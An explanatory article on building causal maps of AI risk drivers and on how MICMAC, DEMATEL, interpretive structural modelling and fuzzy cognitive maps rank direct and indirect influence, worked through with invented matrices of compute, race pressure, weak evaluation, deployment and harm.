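# Direct and indirect influence in expert rankings of AI risk drivers

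## What is a causal map of AI risk drivers, and what counts as indirect influence?

A causal map of AI risk drivers is a diagram of the conditions, or drivers, that raise or lower the chance of harm from artificial intelligence (AI), with arrows showing which driver affects which. Analysts draw these maps from published literature or the judgements of an expert panel, and can then rank the drivers by their influence. A ranking by direct influence counts only the arrows that run straight from one driver to another, while a ranking by total influence also counts indirect influence, meaning effects that pass through other drivers. The two rankings can put different drivers first.

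Suppose several companies are competing to release the most capable AI system, and one of them cuts its safety testing from months to weeks to keep up. The shortened tests miss a dangerous capability, the company releases the system, and people get hurt. An investigator listing the immediate causes would write down the poor testing and the release. A causal map would include both, but it would also show the race pressure behind them, two or three steps away from the injuries.

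Something similar happened in early 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019, *Thinking About Risks From AI*). Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

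### Drivers and harms

A risk driver is a condition that raises or lowers the chance or size of harm from AI. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use a related idea from the philosopher Toby Ord, the existential risk factor. This is a situation that may not be a catastrophe in itself but makes one more likely, or leaves people less able to respond. Their example is a war between great powers, which could push the countries fighting it towards nuclear or biological weapons.

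In ordinary usage, "risk" can mean either an unwanted event or a driver of that event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes four meanings of the word: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. Someone who calls insufficient testing a significant risk is using the second meaning and talking about a driver.

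Lists of AI risks often mix drivers with harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, and their list includes "competitive dynamics" alongside false information and cyberattacks. They define competitive dynamics as a race to develop and deploy AI that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. This definition already includes a causal link, so an expert who rates the severity of the race has to imagine the damage it would lead to, some of which is listed separately. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risks overlap or interact and that their taxonomy required separate labels for them. To avoid counting the same damage twice, a causal map needs to separate drivers from harms more strictly, either by placing harms at the end of the arrows or by leaving them off the map.

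Four drivers are enough for a small map of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day:

- Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI systems.
- Race pressure is the push on companies and states to develop and release AI sooner than they otherwise would, for fear of losing ground to a rival.
- Weak evaluation is low quality in the tests meant to show whether a system is dangerous. The negative wording is deliberate: more of it means more risk, so it points the same way as the other three.
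- Deployment is the release of a system into use, including how soon and how widely.

All four can fall as well as rise. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September 2026, which would count as lower race pressure if it lasted. Industry insiders were doubtful. Later that month, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported their view that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

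Drivers come before harms in the causal chain, and deployment is the driver most easily mistaken for a harm because it comes so late. Most deployments injure nobody, but deployment exposes people to whatever the system turns out to do, and that exposure continues after launch. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use "deployment event" for both the release of a dangerous system and the moment when a system already in use becomes dangerous. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly separates causes from harms. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant capability, the event is the release of the pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

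### From a drawing to a matrix

To make a causal map from expert judgement, a panel first agrees on a list of drivers. Each member then scores how strongly each driver affects every other. Members score the effect of race pressure on weak evaluation, for example, separately from the effect of weak evaluation on race pressure. The organisers average the scores for each pair. Four drivers require 12 scores from each member, and 24 would require 552. Saeri and colleagues had their experts rate risks one at a time, so their study does not show how the risks affect one another, but it does show how a large panel can work. The experts gave ratings and written reasons, saw the others' anonymous answers, and could revise their own over three rounds, a procedure called the Delphi method. The choice of panel and the wording of the questions can both shift the scores.

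The averages go into a table, the influence matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the strength of driver *i*'s direct effect on driver *j*. Here is a fictional one, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 3 (strong effect):

| Effect of the row on the column | Compute | Race pressure | Weak evaluation | Deployment | Influence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | – | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Race pressure | 2 | – | 3 | 2 | 7 |
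| Weak evaluation | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 3 |
| Deployment | 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 3 |
| Influence received | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | |

A driver's row sum is the influence it gives, and its column sum is the influence it receives. In this example, race pressure gives the most, and deployment receives the most while giving little.

Direct influence is the effect of one driver on another with no other mapped driver in between. Race pressure has a direct effect of 2 on deployment because a company afraid of falling behind releases sooner, however good its tests were. Indirect influence passes through at least one other mapped driver. Race pressure influences deployment indirectly through weak evaluation (3 for the first link, 3 for the second) and through compute (2 for the first, 3 for the second). Total influence is the sum of direct and indirect influence, under a stated rule for how much longer paths count.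 Two established methods, MICMAC and DEMATEL, use different rules.

Paths can also form loops. The 3 from deployment to race pressure represents the effect of a launch on rival companies. Race pressure leads to weak evaluation, which leads to deployment, which adds to race pressure, so race pressure indirectly increases itself.

Under these definitions, whether an influence counts as direct depends partly on which drivers the map includes. Removing weak evaluation from the map moves the effect that ran through it into the direct arrow from race pressure to deployment. Adding "time left for testing" as a fifth driver makes part of race pressure's direct effect on weak evaluation indirect. The world is the same in both cases, so a claim that a driver works mainly through indirect channels means little without the list of drivers.

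Indirect influence, on a map of drivers, mostly concerns what happens before a first harm. It can be confused with what Chin calls second-order effects, which come after one. In Chin's example, mass unemployment from automation is a first-order effect, and the political instability that follows is a second-order effect.

### Why causes further back drew attention

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that people who habitually sort AI risks into misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the system or the system that misbehaved, and then aim policy at that step. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how technology shapes people's incentives and surroundings and how those in turn shape the technology. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what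 set off the slide.

They reasoned that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically unchanged. If one company in a race slows down, for example, the others carry on. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses much the same test to define structural risks, as harms that nobody would have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, whether its goals match what people want from it) or one system's safety controls.

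A catalogue of risks can record little about indirect influence. Slattery and colleagues (2024), in *The AI risk repository*, coded each risk in a large database by who or what causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and when it occurs. They found that the source documents presented 62% of the risks as arising after deployment and 13% before it. These figures do not prove that people neglect earlier causes, since a system usually has to be in use before it hurts anyone. But these three labels cannot record that one risk contributes to another.

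Critch and Krueger came closer to a causal map by sorting dangers by their causal distance from human extinction. Tier 1 risks are one step away, such as the deployment of an AI system whose developers failed to recognise that humanity could not survive it. Tier 2 risks, such as unsafe development races, are two steps away and make Tier 1 risks more likely. Teams in a race are tempted to divert resources from safety, which makes them more likely to misjudge what they have built. Races also make it harder to put security against theft or accidental release in place. Nobody has estimated the strength of these causal links, so the tiers show how many steps a race is from extinction but not how much it matters.

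*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) goes further and focuses on interactions between drivers. Releasing a powerful system too early can cause an accident directly. Even without a malfunction, it can also give cyberattackers an advantage over defenders, raise tension between states and so contribute to a conflict. Kilian pays particular attention to feedback loops. For example, companies speed up deployment and may cut corners on safety to stay ahead, while states invest in AI for national security. That investment intensifies the commercial race, and the cycle repeats. Kilian draws some of this as a causal loop diagram, with plus and minus signs on the arrows, but presents it as an example and does not quantify the effects. Kilian also concedes that sorting the risks by which cause came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

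That concession points to a weakness in the idea of structural risk, since almost any accident, including Uber's, has incentives somewhere behind it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the term could be reserved for risks where structural causes are especially important, but warns that this category would have vague boundaries. The problem is smaller for someone building an influence matrix, who only has to say which drivers affect which others and how strongly, without deciding whether a risk is structural.

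Kasirzadeh (2024, since revised) gives another reason to follow long paths. People usually picture an AI catastrophe as "decisive", meaning one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system escaping control. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up, interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In an example scenario set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have been weakening institutions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, unrest spreads among people who no longer trust any news source, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

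This thought experiment shows that such a path is conceivable but doesn't estimate how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a ranking by direct influence would miss much of the danger, because no single step in the story looks existential. Even an influence matrix would capture only part of the danger, because it gives each link one fixed strength. The accumulative story depends on thresholds, so a shock that a healthy society would absorb could bring down a weakened one.

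### Influence on the system and influence on harm

The "most important" driver can mean the one with the most influence on the whole system, counting its effects on every other driver on the map. It can also mean the one with the most influence on the final harm, counting only the paths that end in harm.

The fictional matrix shows how much a driver's influence on the system can differ from its influence on harm. Deployment gives 3 points of influence, which ties it for last, but the matrix has no column for harm. If we add one and assume that only deployment has an arrow into it, deployment becomes the only driver with direct influence on harm. Race pressure, which has the highest row sum, then affects harm only through deployment. The 2 from race pressure to compute counts in full towards influence on the system, but it counts towards influence on harm only to the extent that extra compute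 affects deployment, either directly or by weakening evaluation. A driver that influenced several others but had no route to harm could score high on influence on the system and zero on influence on harm.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen had the second meaning in mind. Their map runs from present-day AI, through its effects on power relations, cybersecurity and the information people rely on, to established sources of existential risk such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. The map has no weights, so they compared the effects by how many of those sources each one reaches. Relations between states appeared especially important because tension between states acts on five of the six sources, while relations between states and their citizens reach only one, a stable repressive regime. Cybersecurity has no arrow to any source of risk and acts solely through relations between states. It would therefore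 score zero in a count of direct links to catastrophe, but a count of indirect links would include whatever those relations go on to cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call deductions of this kind "speculative at best", because counting arrows leaves out how strong each one is.

Scores from a panel would supply the missing strengths. But if the panel scores only pairs of drivers and the list includes no harm, the result measures influence on the system, and no rule for adding up the paths can turn it into a measure of influence on harm.

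## How is indirect influence calculated?

Analysts commonly use four methods to add indirect influence to a table of direct influences. MICMAC repeatedly multiplies the table by itself until the drivers' ranking stops changing. DEMATEL scales the table down and adds up the influence along paths of every length. Interpretive structural modelling records only whether one driver can reach another, directly or through others. A fuzzy cognitive map simulates how a change in one driver spreads to the rest. All four methods start from a panel's judgements about pairs of drivers and combine them along chains of influence. They can reveal indirect effects that nobody on the panel had worked out, but they can't correct a wrong score.

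Three drivers from the fictional matrix are enough to show the arithmetic. Leave out compute, and write 1 wherever there is a link and 0 wherever there is none:

| Effect of the row on the column | Race pressure | Weak evaluation | Deployment | Influence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Weak evaluation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This map keeps the loop through weak evaluation and deployment and adds a shorter one from race pressure to deployment and back. Race pressure ranks first in direct influence, and weak evaluation and deployment tie for second.

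### MICMAC

Call the table *A*, and let aᵢⱼ stand for the entry in row *i* and column *j*. Multiplying *A* by itself gives a new table, A², with the entries

(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ aₖⱼ

where *k* runs over all the drivers. Each term tries out one driver *k* as a stop between *i* and *j*. The product aᵢₖaₖⱼ is 1 if *i* affects *k* and *k* affects *j*, and 0 if either link is missing, so the sum counts the two-step paths from *i* to *j*. From race pressure to deployment there is one, through weak evaluation. If the entries are strengths instead of ones, each path contributes the product of its links. In the full fictional matrix, the paths from race pressure to deployment through weak evaluation and through compute contribute 3 × 3 and 2 × 3, which makes the entry 15.

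Every further multiplication by *A* adds one more link, so Aⁿ counts the paths of exactly *n* steps. These paths may visit the same driver more than once, and a loop therefore adds to the count each time round. At each power the analyst sums the rows, ranks the drivers, and stops when the ranking no longer changes. On the three-driver map the row sums are:

| Path length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
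|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Deployment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Weak evaluation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The order stays the same from the fourth power on. Deployment now ranks above weak evaluation, although each has a single arrow, because deployment's arrow leads to race pressure, which affects both of the others.

The settled order is normally that of the table's dominant eigenvector. An eigenvector is a list of scores, one for each driver, that keeps its proportions when *A* multiplies it, so A*v* = λ*v*, where *v* is the list and the number λ is its eigenvalue. QuantEcon's *The Perron-Frobenius Theorem*, part of an online economics course, shows that when a table has no negative entries, its largest eigenvalue controls how its powers behave in the long run. Here that eigenvalue is about 1.32, and the row sums approach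 the proportions 1.75 for race pressure, 1.32 for deployment and 1 for weak evaluation. The equation makes a driver's score proportional to the combined scores of the drivers it affects, weighted by the strength of each link, so a driver ranks high by influencing other influential drivers.

The order doesn't always settle. If we delete the link from weak evaluation to deployment, the only remaining loop takes two steps. The row sums for race pressure and deployment are then 2 and 1, then 1 and 2, and keep alternating, so which one ranks higher depends on whether the analyst stops at an odd or an even power. If we instead delete the link from deployment to race pressure, no loop remains and no path is longer than two steps, so A³ is all zeros and gives no ranking. If the map splits into two unconnected groups, the group with the larger eigenvalue eventually takes all the top places, however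 strong the direct links in the other group are. We can safely expect the order to settle only when every driver can reach every other and the loop lengths have no common divisor above 1.

MICMAC comes from *la prospective*, a French tradition of foresight whose practitioners treat the future as open and look for ways to shape it. The name abbreviates the French for "cross-impact matrix, multiplication applied to a ranking". *Méthode de hiérarchisation des éléments d'un système* (Duperrin and Godet, 1973) introduced it in a study of nuclear power for the French atomic energy commission. A multidisciplinary team agreed on 51 factors, from fast reactors to the disappearance of traditional values, then considered all 2,601 cells of the matrix and found a link in about a tenth.

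This first version ranked the factors by loops instead of row sums. The diagonal entry (Aⁿ)ᵢᵢ counts the *n*-step paths that start and end at factor *i*, and Duperrin and Godet took it as the measure of importance. By their count, 19 factors changed rank between loops of six and seven steps, two between eight and nine, and none between nine and 13, so they adopted the ranking for 13. Some factors ended up far from where a simple count of their links had put them:

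| Factor | Rank by number of links | Rank by 13-step loops |
|---|---|---|
| Public sensitivity to side effects such as pollution | 5 | 1 |
| Accidental nuclear catastrophe | 26 | 15 |
| Problems in finding sites | 32 | 19 |
| Waste and exhaustion of natural resources | 5 | 16 |
| Revolutionary invention | 10 | 29 |
| Industrial agriculture | 20 | 39 |

Together, economic and technical factors fell from 11 of the top 25 places in the count of links to seven in the count of loops, while ecological factors rose from five to nine.

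Ranking factors by loops differs from ranking them by row sums, because after many multiplications a factor's diagonal entry is proportional to the product of its long-run scores for influence given and influence received. A factor that affects everything but receives no influence lies on no loop and scores zero. The row-sum version, which most later users mean by MICMAC, appears in *Prospective et aide à la décision* (2009), a brochure from the French consultancy SEMA. The online archive gives the 2009 date, but the text places the bombing of Hiroshima thirty years back, so the brochure must date from the mid-1970s. Row sums of the multiplied matrix give each factor's influence, and column sums give its dependence. Analysts plot one against the other to separate factors that drive the system from those that mostly respond to it. Factors that score high on both are unstable, because a change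 in any of them feeds back to it through the loops.

SEMA, which sold the method, presented the nuclear study as a success because public sensitivity had ranked first in 1972 and a public debate that began in 1975 helped to slow the French nuclear programme. But this is one successful prediction, picked out afterwards. SEMA's brochure ranks siting problems 10th, while Duperrin and Godet ranked them 19th. This is probably a mistake in the brochure, since the other changes it lists match the original. The two texts also explain the fall of "revolutionary invention" differently, and the calculation can't show which explanation is right. Duperrin and Godet suspected that they had defined the factor too vaguely, while SEMA took the fall as a sign that the system's inertia would blunt the effect of any invention.

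Later users replaced yes-or-no links with ratings of strength. Arcade, Godet and colleagues, in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, describe a scale from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), with an empty cell for no influence. They warn panels not to record a direct link from *i* to *j* when the influence runs through another variable on the list. Multiplication already counts that path, so a direct link would count the same influence twice. They also warn against linking two variables that move together only because a third affects both. In their experience, the ranking stops changing once paths of four or five steps are included, and the software stops at the ninth power of the matrix.

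Arcade and colleagues illustrate the result with a study of an African country that covered 65 variables. Economic management capacity came first in both the direct and the MICMAC ranking, but the results of development aid rose from 10th in the direct ranking to third in the MICMAC ranking, and the productivity of investment fell from third to 10th. Arcade and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the results of such studies confirm what the group already thought. They see the main value in the other 20%, which they advise groups to examine and criticise.

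MICMAC does not discount longer paths. Its final matrix, Aⁿ, covers only paths of exactly *n* steps. Arcade and colleagues describe it as covering all paths of up to *n* steps, and so both direct and indirect influence, but that would be true only of the sum A + A² + … + Aⁿ. Direct links affect the settled ranking only as parts of longer paths. Duperrin and Godet themselves thought longer loops were less meaningful, but they defended the ranking at 13 steps because long loops contain the short ones, often several times over. However, how often a short loop recurs depends on how it combines with other loops, and doesn't measure how much it matters. When they later wrote scenarios, they used loops of no more than five steps, because an influence takes longer to arrive when it passes through more links.

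Their ranking also ignored the direction of each effect. The team had marked every link as positive or negative, but the program recorded both as 1. A separate program kept the signs and found 22 four-step loops through one of the study's targets, 900 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in the year 2000. Eleven reinforced the target and 11 worked against it, but the ranking would have counted all 22 in its favour.

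### DEMATEL

DEMATEL, short for "decision-making trial and evaluation laboratory", gives longer paths less weight. Emilio Fontela and André Gabus developed it in the early 1970s at the Geneva centre of Battelle, an American research institute. Ahmad, Islam and colleagues (2024) set out the usual steps in *Analysis of Internet of Things Implementation Barriers in the Cold Supply Chain*, a study of what stops companies from using connected sensors to monitor refrigerated goods. The experts score each barrier's influence on every other barrier from 0 (none) to 4 (very high), and their averaged scores form the matrix *A*.

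The next step divides every entry by the same number, the scaling divisor *s*:

N = A / s

*Study on the Identification of Financial Risk Path Under the Digital Transformation* (Dong, 2023) divides *A* by its largest row sum. Ahmad and colleagues divide by the largest row sum or the largest column sum, whichever is smaller. Both sums are 2 on the three-driver map, so each link in *N* has a strength of ½. A two-step path then counts for ¼ and a three-step path for ⅛.

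The total influence matrix *T* adds up paths of every length:

T = N + N² + N³ + …

Nobody has to add infinitely many tables. Multiply the first *m* terms by (I − N), where *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Almost everything cancels, and N − Nᵐ⁺¹ is left. If the powers of *N* shrink towards zero, the last term disappears as *m* grows, so T(I − N) = N and therefore

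T = N(I − N)⁻¹

where the exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. Dong calls this an approximate calculation, but it is exact whenever the sum converges.

The sum converges if every eigenvalue of *N* is smaller than 1 in absolute value, that is, if *s* is larger than the largest eigenvalue of *A*. That eigenvalue can never exceed the largest row sum, so the usual divisors are almost always big enough. They fail when the divisor equals the eigenvalue. For example, if a map has only two drivers and each affects the other with strength 3, the largest row sum is 3, and dividing by it gives two links of strength 1. An effect then passes back and forth without weakening, so the sum grows forever and (I − N) has no inverse. A slightly larger divisor solves the problem.

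DEMATEL reads two indices from *T*. Write *R* for a driver's row sum in that matrix and *C* for its column sum. Prominence is R + C and relation is R − C. On the three-driver map they come out as follows:

| | Influence given (R) | Influence received (C) | Prominence (R + C) | Relation (R − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 2.6 | 1.8 | 4.4 | +0.8 |
| Weak evaluation | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
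| Deployment | 1.8 | 2.6 | 4.4 | −0.8 |

A driver with a positive relation is a net cause, and one with a negative relation is a net receiver. Race pressure and deployment tie on prominence, although race pressure mostly gives influence and deployment mostly receives it. Ahmad and colleagues base their final ranking on prominence and treat it as a measure of importance, so a driver can rank first because all the others act on it. *R* is the better measure for finding which driver has the most influence.

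Subtracting *N* from *T* gives the indirect influence, N² + N³ + …. In the example, race pressure exerts 1.0 of direct and 1.6 of indirect influence, and deployment exerts 0.5 and 1.3. Each indirect figure includes the driver's effect on itself. For race pressure, this effect is 0.6 and comes entirely from the loops.

The row sums of *T* are a version of Katz centrality, which the statistician Leo Katz proposed in 1953 for measuring status in social networks. Katz also counted paths of every length and multiplied by a fixed fraction for each step. In DEMATEL that fraction is 1/*s*. If the divisor *s* is very large, direct links contribute almost all of the total, and the order of the drivers approaches the direct ranking. As the divisor falls towards the largest eigenvalue of *A*, long paths contribute most of the total, and the order approaches the one MICMAC settles on, provided that every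 driver can reach every other.

### Interpretive structural modelling

Interpretive structural modelling (ISM) records whether one driver influences another, but not how strongly. Ahmad and colleagues credit it to J. Warfield, who developed it in 1973 to study complex social and economic systems. For each pair of drivers, the experts choose one of four answers: *i* influences *j*, *j* influences *i*, each influences the other, or neither does. The analyst converts the answers into a matrix of 1s and 0s, then fills in the indirect links by transitivity. If *i* influences *k* and *k* influences *j*, the cell for *i*'s influence on *j* gets a 1. The analyst repeats this step until no new 1s appear.

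The result is the reachability matrix. Adding up the powers of *A* and replacing every positive number with 1 would give the same matrix, which shows how much information ISM discards. A driver's row sum, called its driving power, is the number of drivers it can reach. Its column sum, called its dependence, is the number of drivers that can reach it.

The analyst then sorts the drivers into levels. The top level contains the drivers that reach no others except those that can reach them back. The analyst removes these drivers and repeats the test on the rest until every driver has a level, with the deepest causes at the bottom.

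This procedure produces no ranking on the three-driver map, because one loop runs through all three drivers, so every driver reaches every other. All three have the same driving power and dependence and land on one level. Adding compute back makes no difference, because race pressure affects compute and compute affects deployment. Arcade and colleagues describe a similar limit. They sort variables into a hierarchy by merging each set of interlinked variables into one, and they note that the hierarchy no longer matters much if most variables belong to the same set. A map of AI drivers with several feedback loops could easily have this problem.

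ISM also loses the difference between weak and strong links. Ahmad and colleagues ran ISM and DEMATEL on the same panel of 30 experts, and checked that anyone who reported an influence in ISM also gave it a DEMATEL score of at least 1 out of 4. A link that is very weak in DEMATEL therefore counts in full in ISM. A chain of weak links also gets the same 1 in ISM as a strong direct effect, so a single doubtful yes can add many indirect links to the map.

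In papers that use ISM, including the one by Ahmad and colleagues, "MICMAC analysis" usually means a chart of driving power against dependence, drawn from the reachability matrix. Making this chart doesn't involve multiplying a matrix repeatedly until the ranking stops changing. Balouli (2026), in *MICMAC in Prospective and Foresight Studies*, counted 921 articles from 2016 to 2025 and found that 52.9% paired MICMAC with ISM alone, while 8.5% used MICMAC by itself. Counting combinations with a third method and variants of ISM, almost nine in ten used ISM in some form. The search covered only English articles containing the phrase "micmac analysis", so it probably missed much of the French foresight work. Even so, when a recent study has MICMAC in its title, it is worth checking whether its ranking counts paths or only records whether they exist.

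### Fuzzy cognitive maps

A fuzzy cognitive map treats the drivers as quantities that rise and fall together. It is called "fuzzy" because a driver can be partly active instead of only on or off. The engineer Bart Kosko introduced these maps in 1986. *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) lists them with DEMATEL, ISM and MICMAC as methods for modelling causal structure.

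Each link has a weight wᵢⱼ between −1 and 1, and a negative weight means that more of *i* leads to less of *j*. Each driver has a level xⱼ(t) at step *t*. The map updates all the levels at once, again and again:

xⱼ(t + 1) = f( Σᵢ wᵢⱼ xᵢ(t) )

The sum combines all the influences on driver *j*. Many versions also add the driver's own previous level, so that the driver keeps some of its value when nothing acts on it. The function *f* limits the result to a fixed range, so that loops can't raise a level indefinitely. One common choice is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which keeps levels between −1 and 1 and leaves 0 at 0. Another is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which keeps them between 0 and 1.

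To measure a driver's influence, the analyst lets the map settle, changes one driver, lets the map settle again and compares the levels. Suppose race pressure affects weak evaluation with a weight of 0.8 and deployment with a weight of 0.4, and weak evaluation affects deployment with a weight of 0.8. These weights are invented, like the rest of the example. All levels start at 0, and the analyst raises race pressure to 1 and holds it there:

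1. After one step, weak evaluation stands at tanh(0.8) = 0.66 and deployment at tanh(0.4) = 0.38. Only the direct links have acted so far.
2. After two steps, deployment receives 0.4 from race pressure and 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.53 from weak evaluation. It rises to tanh(0.93) = 0.73.
3. After that, nothing changes.

The indirect path added 0.35 to deployment. Its input in the second step was larger than the direct link's, but it had a smaller effect because the squashing function flattens out as levels rise. Influence in a fuzzy cognitive map therefore depends on both the size of the input and what else is already active, and raising two drivers together may not have the same effect as the sum of raising each alone. MICMAC and DEMATEL have no such saturation, so a link has the same strength whatever the state of the system.

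Because links have signs, the effects of different paths can offset each other. If the panel had worded the second driver as "evaluation quality", both of its links would be negative. Race pressure would lower quality, lower quality would raise deployment, and deployment would still end at 0.73. If deployment also prompted regulation, and regulation reduced race pressure, the drivers would form a loop. When the analyst raised race pressure without holding it there, the loop would bring it back down. A calculation that ignores signs would count the same loop as extra influence for all three drivers.

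A map of this kind may settle on fixed levels, repeat a cycle, or keep changing without any pattern, depending on the weights and the squashing function. If it settles, the analyst can shift each driver by the same amount in turn and rank the drivers by how much the others change. If the map includes a harm, the analyst can instead rank the drivers by how much that harm changes. The steps don't represent a fixed length of time, and the levels are not probabilities, which would require a different kind of model, such as a Bayesian network.

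### What each method counts

The entries describe the standard form of each method. For MICMAC that means the version with row sums.

| Method | Direct links | Path length | Strength | Sign | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | Counts nothing else | One step | Yes | No | No |
| MICMAC | Only as parts of longer paths, once the order has settled | Exactly *n* steps, with no discount | Yes, if the panel scores it | No | Yes, each time round a loop |
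| DEMATEL | Yes | Every length, with a further division by *s* at each step | Yes | No | Yes, with less weight each time round |
| ISM | Yes, as yes or no | Any length, all counted alike | No | No | Puts all the drivers in a loop on one level |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Yes | As many steps as the simulation runs | Yes, but effects level off | Yes | Yes, and loops can reinforce or dampen a change |

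## When does counting indirect influence change the ranking?

Counting indirect influence changes the ranking when a driver with a modest direct score affects influential drivers, while a higher-ranked driver mostly affects factors that influence nothing else. When nearly every driver affects nearly every other at about the same strength, the two rankings are much the same.

### An invented example

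The scores below are invented and differ from those in the earlier fictional matrix. They cover the same four drivers, on the same scale from 0 to 3, and add harm as a fifth variable.

| Effect of the row on the column | Compute | Race pressure | Weak evaluation | Deployment | Harm | Influence given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | – | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Race pressure | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
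| Weak evaluation | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Deployment | 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Influence received | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 6 | |

A launch now also leaves less time to test the next system (1). Weak evaluation has its own link to harm (3), because it leaves dangers undetected. Harm has no outgoing arrows, so it doesn't influence any other factor.

Deployment has the most direct influence, followed by race pressure, weak evaluation and compute.

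### How the order changes

The largest row sum and the largest column sum are both 6, so DEMATEL's scaling divisor is 6. Sorted by path length, the total influence each driver gives looks like this (some rows are off by 0.01 because of rounding):

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 2.01 |
| Deployment | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.83 |
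| Compute | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.45 |
| Weak evaluation | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Counting indirect influence moves race pressure above deployment and compute above weak evaluation. Two-step paths are enough to cause both changes. When only paths of up to two steps are counted, race pressure leads deployment by 1.47 to 1.39, and compute leads weak evaluation by 0.97 to 0.83. Including longer paths widens both gaps.

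Before the division, the two-step paths from race pressure have a combined strength of 23. Paths through deployment contribute 12 (a first link of 2 times deployment's direct score of 6), those through weak evaluation contribute 8, and those through compute contribute 3. Deployment's own two-step paths total only 14, with 10 through race pressure and 4 through weak evaluation. Half of deployment's direct score is its 3 for harm, which adds no two-step paths because a path stops when it reaches harm.

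The other pair, compute and weak evaluation, differs for the same reason. Compute has only two links, but they lead to the two strongest drivers, so its two-step paths total 17, with 12 through deployment and 5 through race pressure. Weak evaluation has 3 of its 4 points on its link to harm. The remaining point is on its link to deployment, so its two-step paths total 6.

The change at the top therefore depends on including harm in the map. Without the harm column, deployment's direct score would be 3, and race pressure would lead both rankings.

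MICMAC changes the order further, because it gives longer paths no discount. These are the row sums of the successive powers of the matrix:

| Path length | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 5 | 23 | 57 | 183 | 521 |
| Compute | 3 | 17 | 51 | 161 | 439 |
| Deployment | 6 | 14 | 52 | 128 | 418 |
| Weak evaluation | 4 | 6 | 14 | 52 | 128 |

From the fourth power on, the order is race pressure, compute, deployment, weak evaluation. Compute has moved from last place to second, and deployment from first to third. DEMATEL ranks deployment above compute only because it includes deployment's large direct score.

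At the third power, deployment is briefly ahead of compute, by 52 to 51, so an analyst who stopped there would report a different second place. Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, point out that MICMAC's users assume without proof that the ranking will settle, and rarely check. Printing the row sums for several successive powers, as above, would let readers check whether it has settled.

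### Other indices, other leaders

DEMATEL's other indices rank the same five variables differently again:

| | Compute | Race pressure | Weak evaluation | Deployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence given | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Total influence given | 1.45 | 2.01 | 0.97 | 1.83 | 0 |
| Total influence received | 0.34 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.48 | 2.29 |
| Prominence | 1.79 | 3.06 | 2.07 | 3.31 | 2.29 |
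| Relation | +1.10 | +0.96 | −0.12 | +0.35 | −2.29 |
| Total effect on harm | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.78 | – |

Deployment ranks first on prominence because it both gives and receives a lot of influence. Harm ranks third on prominence even though it influences nothing. Compute ranks first on relation because it receives very little influence, although it gives less than race pressure does.

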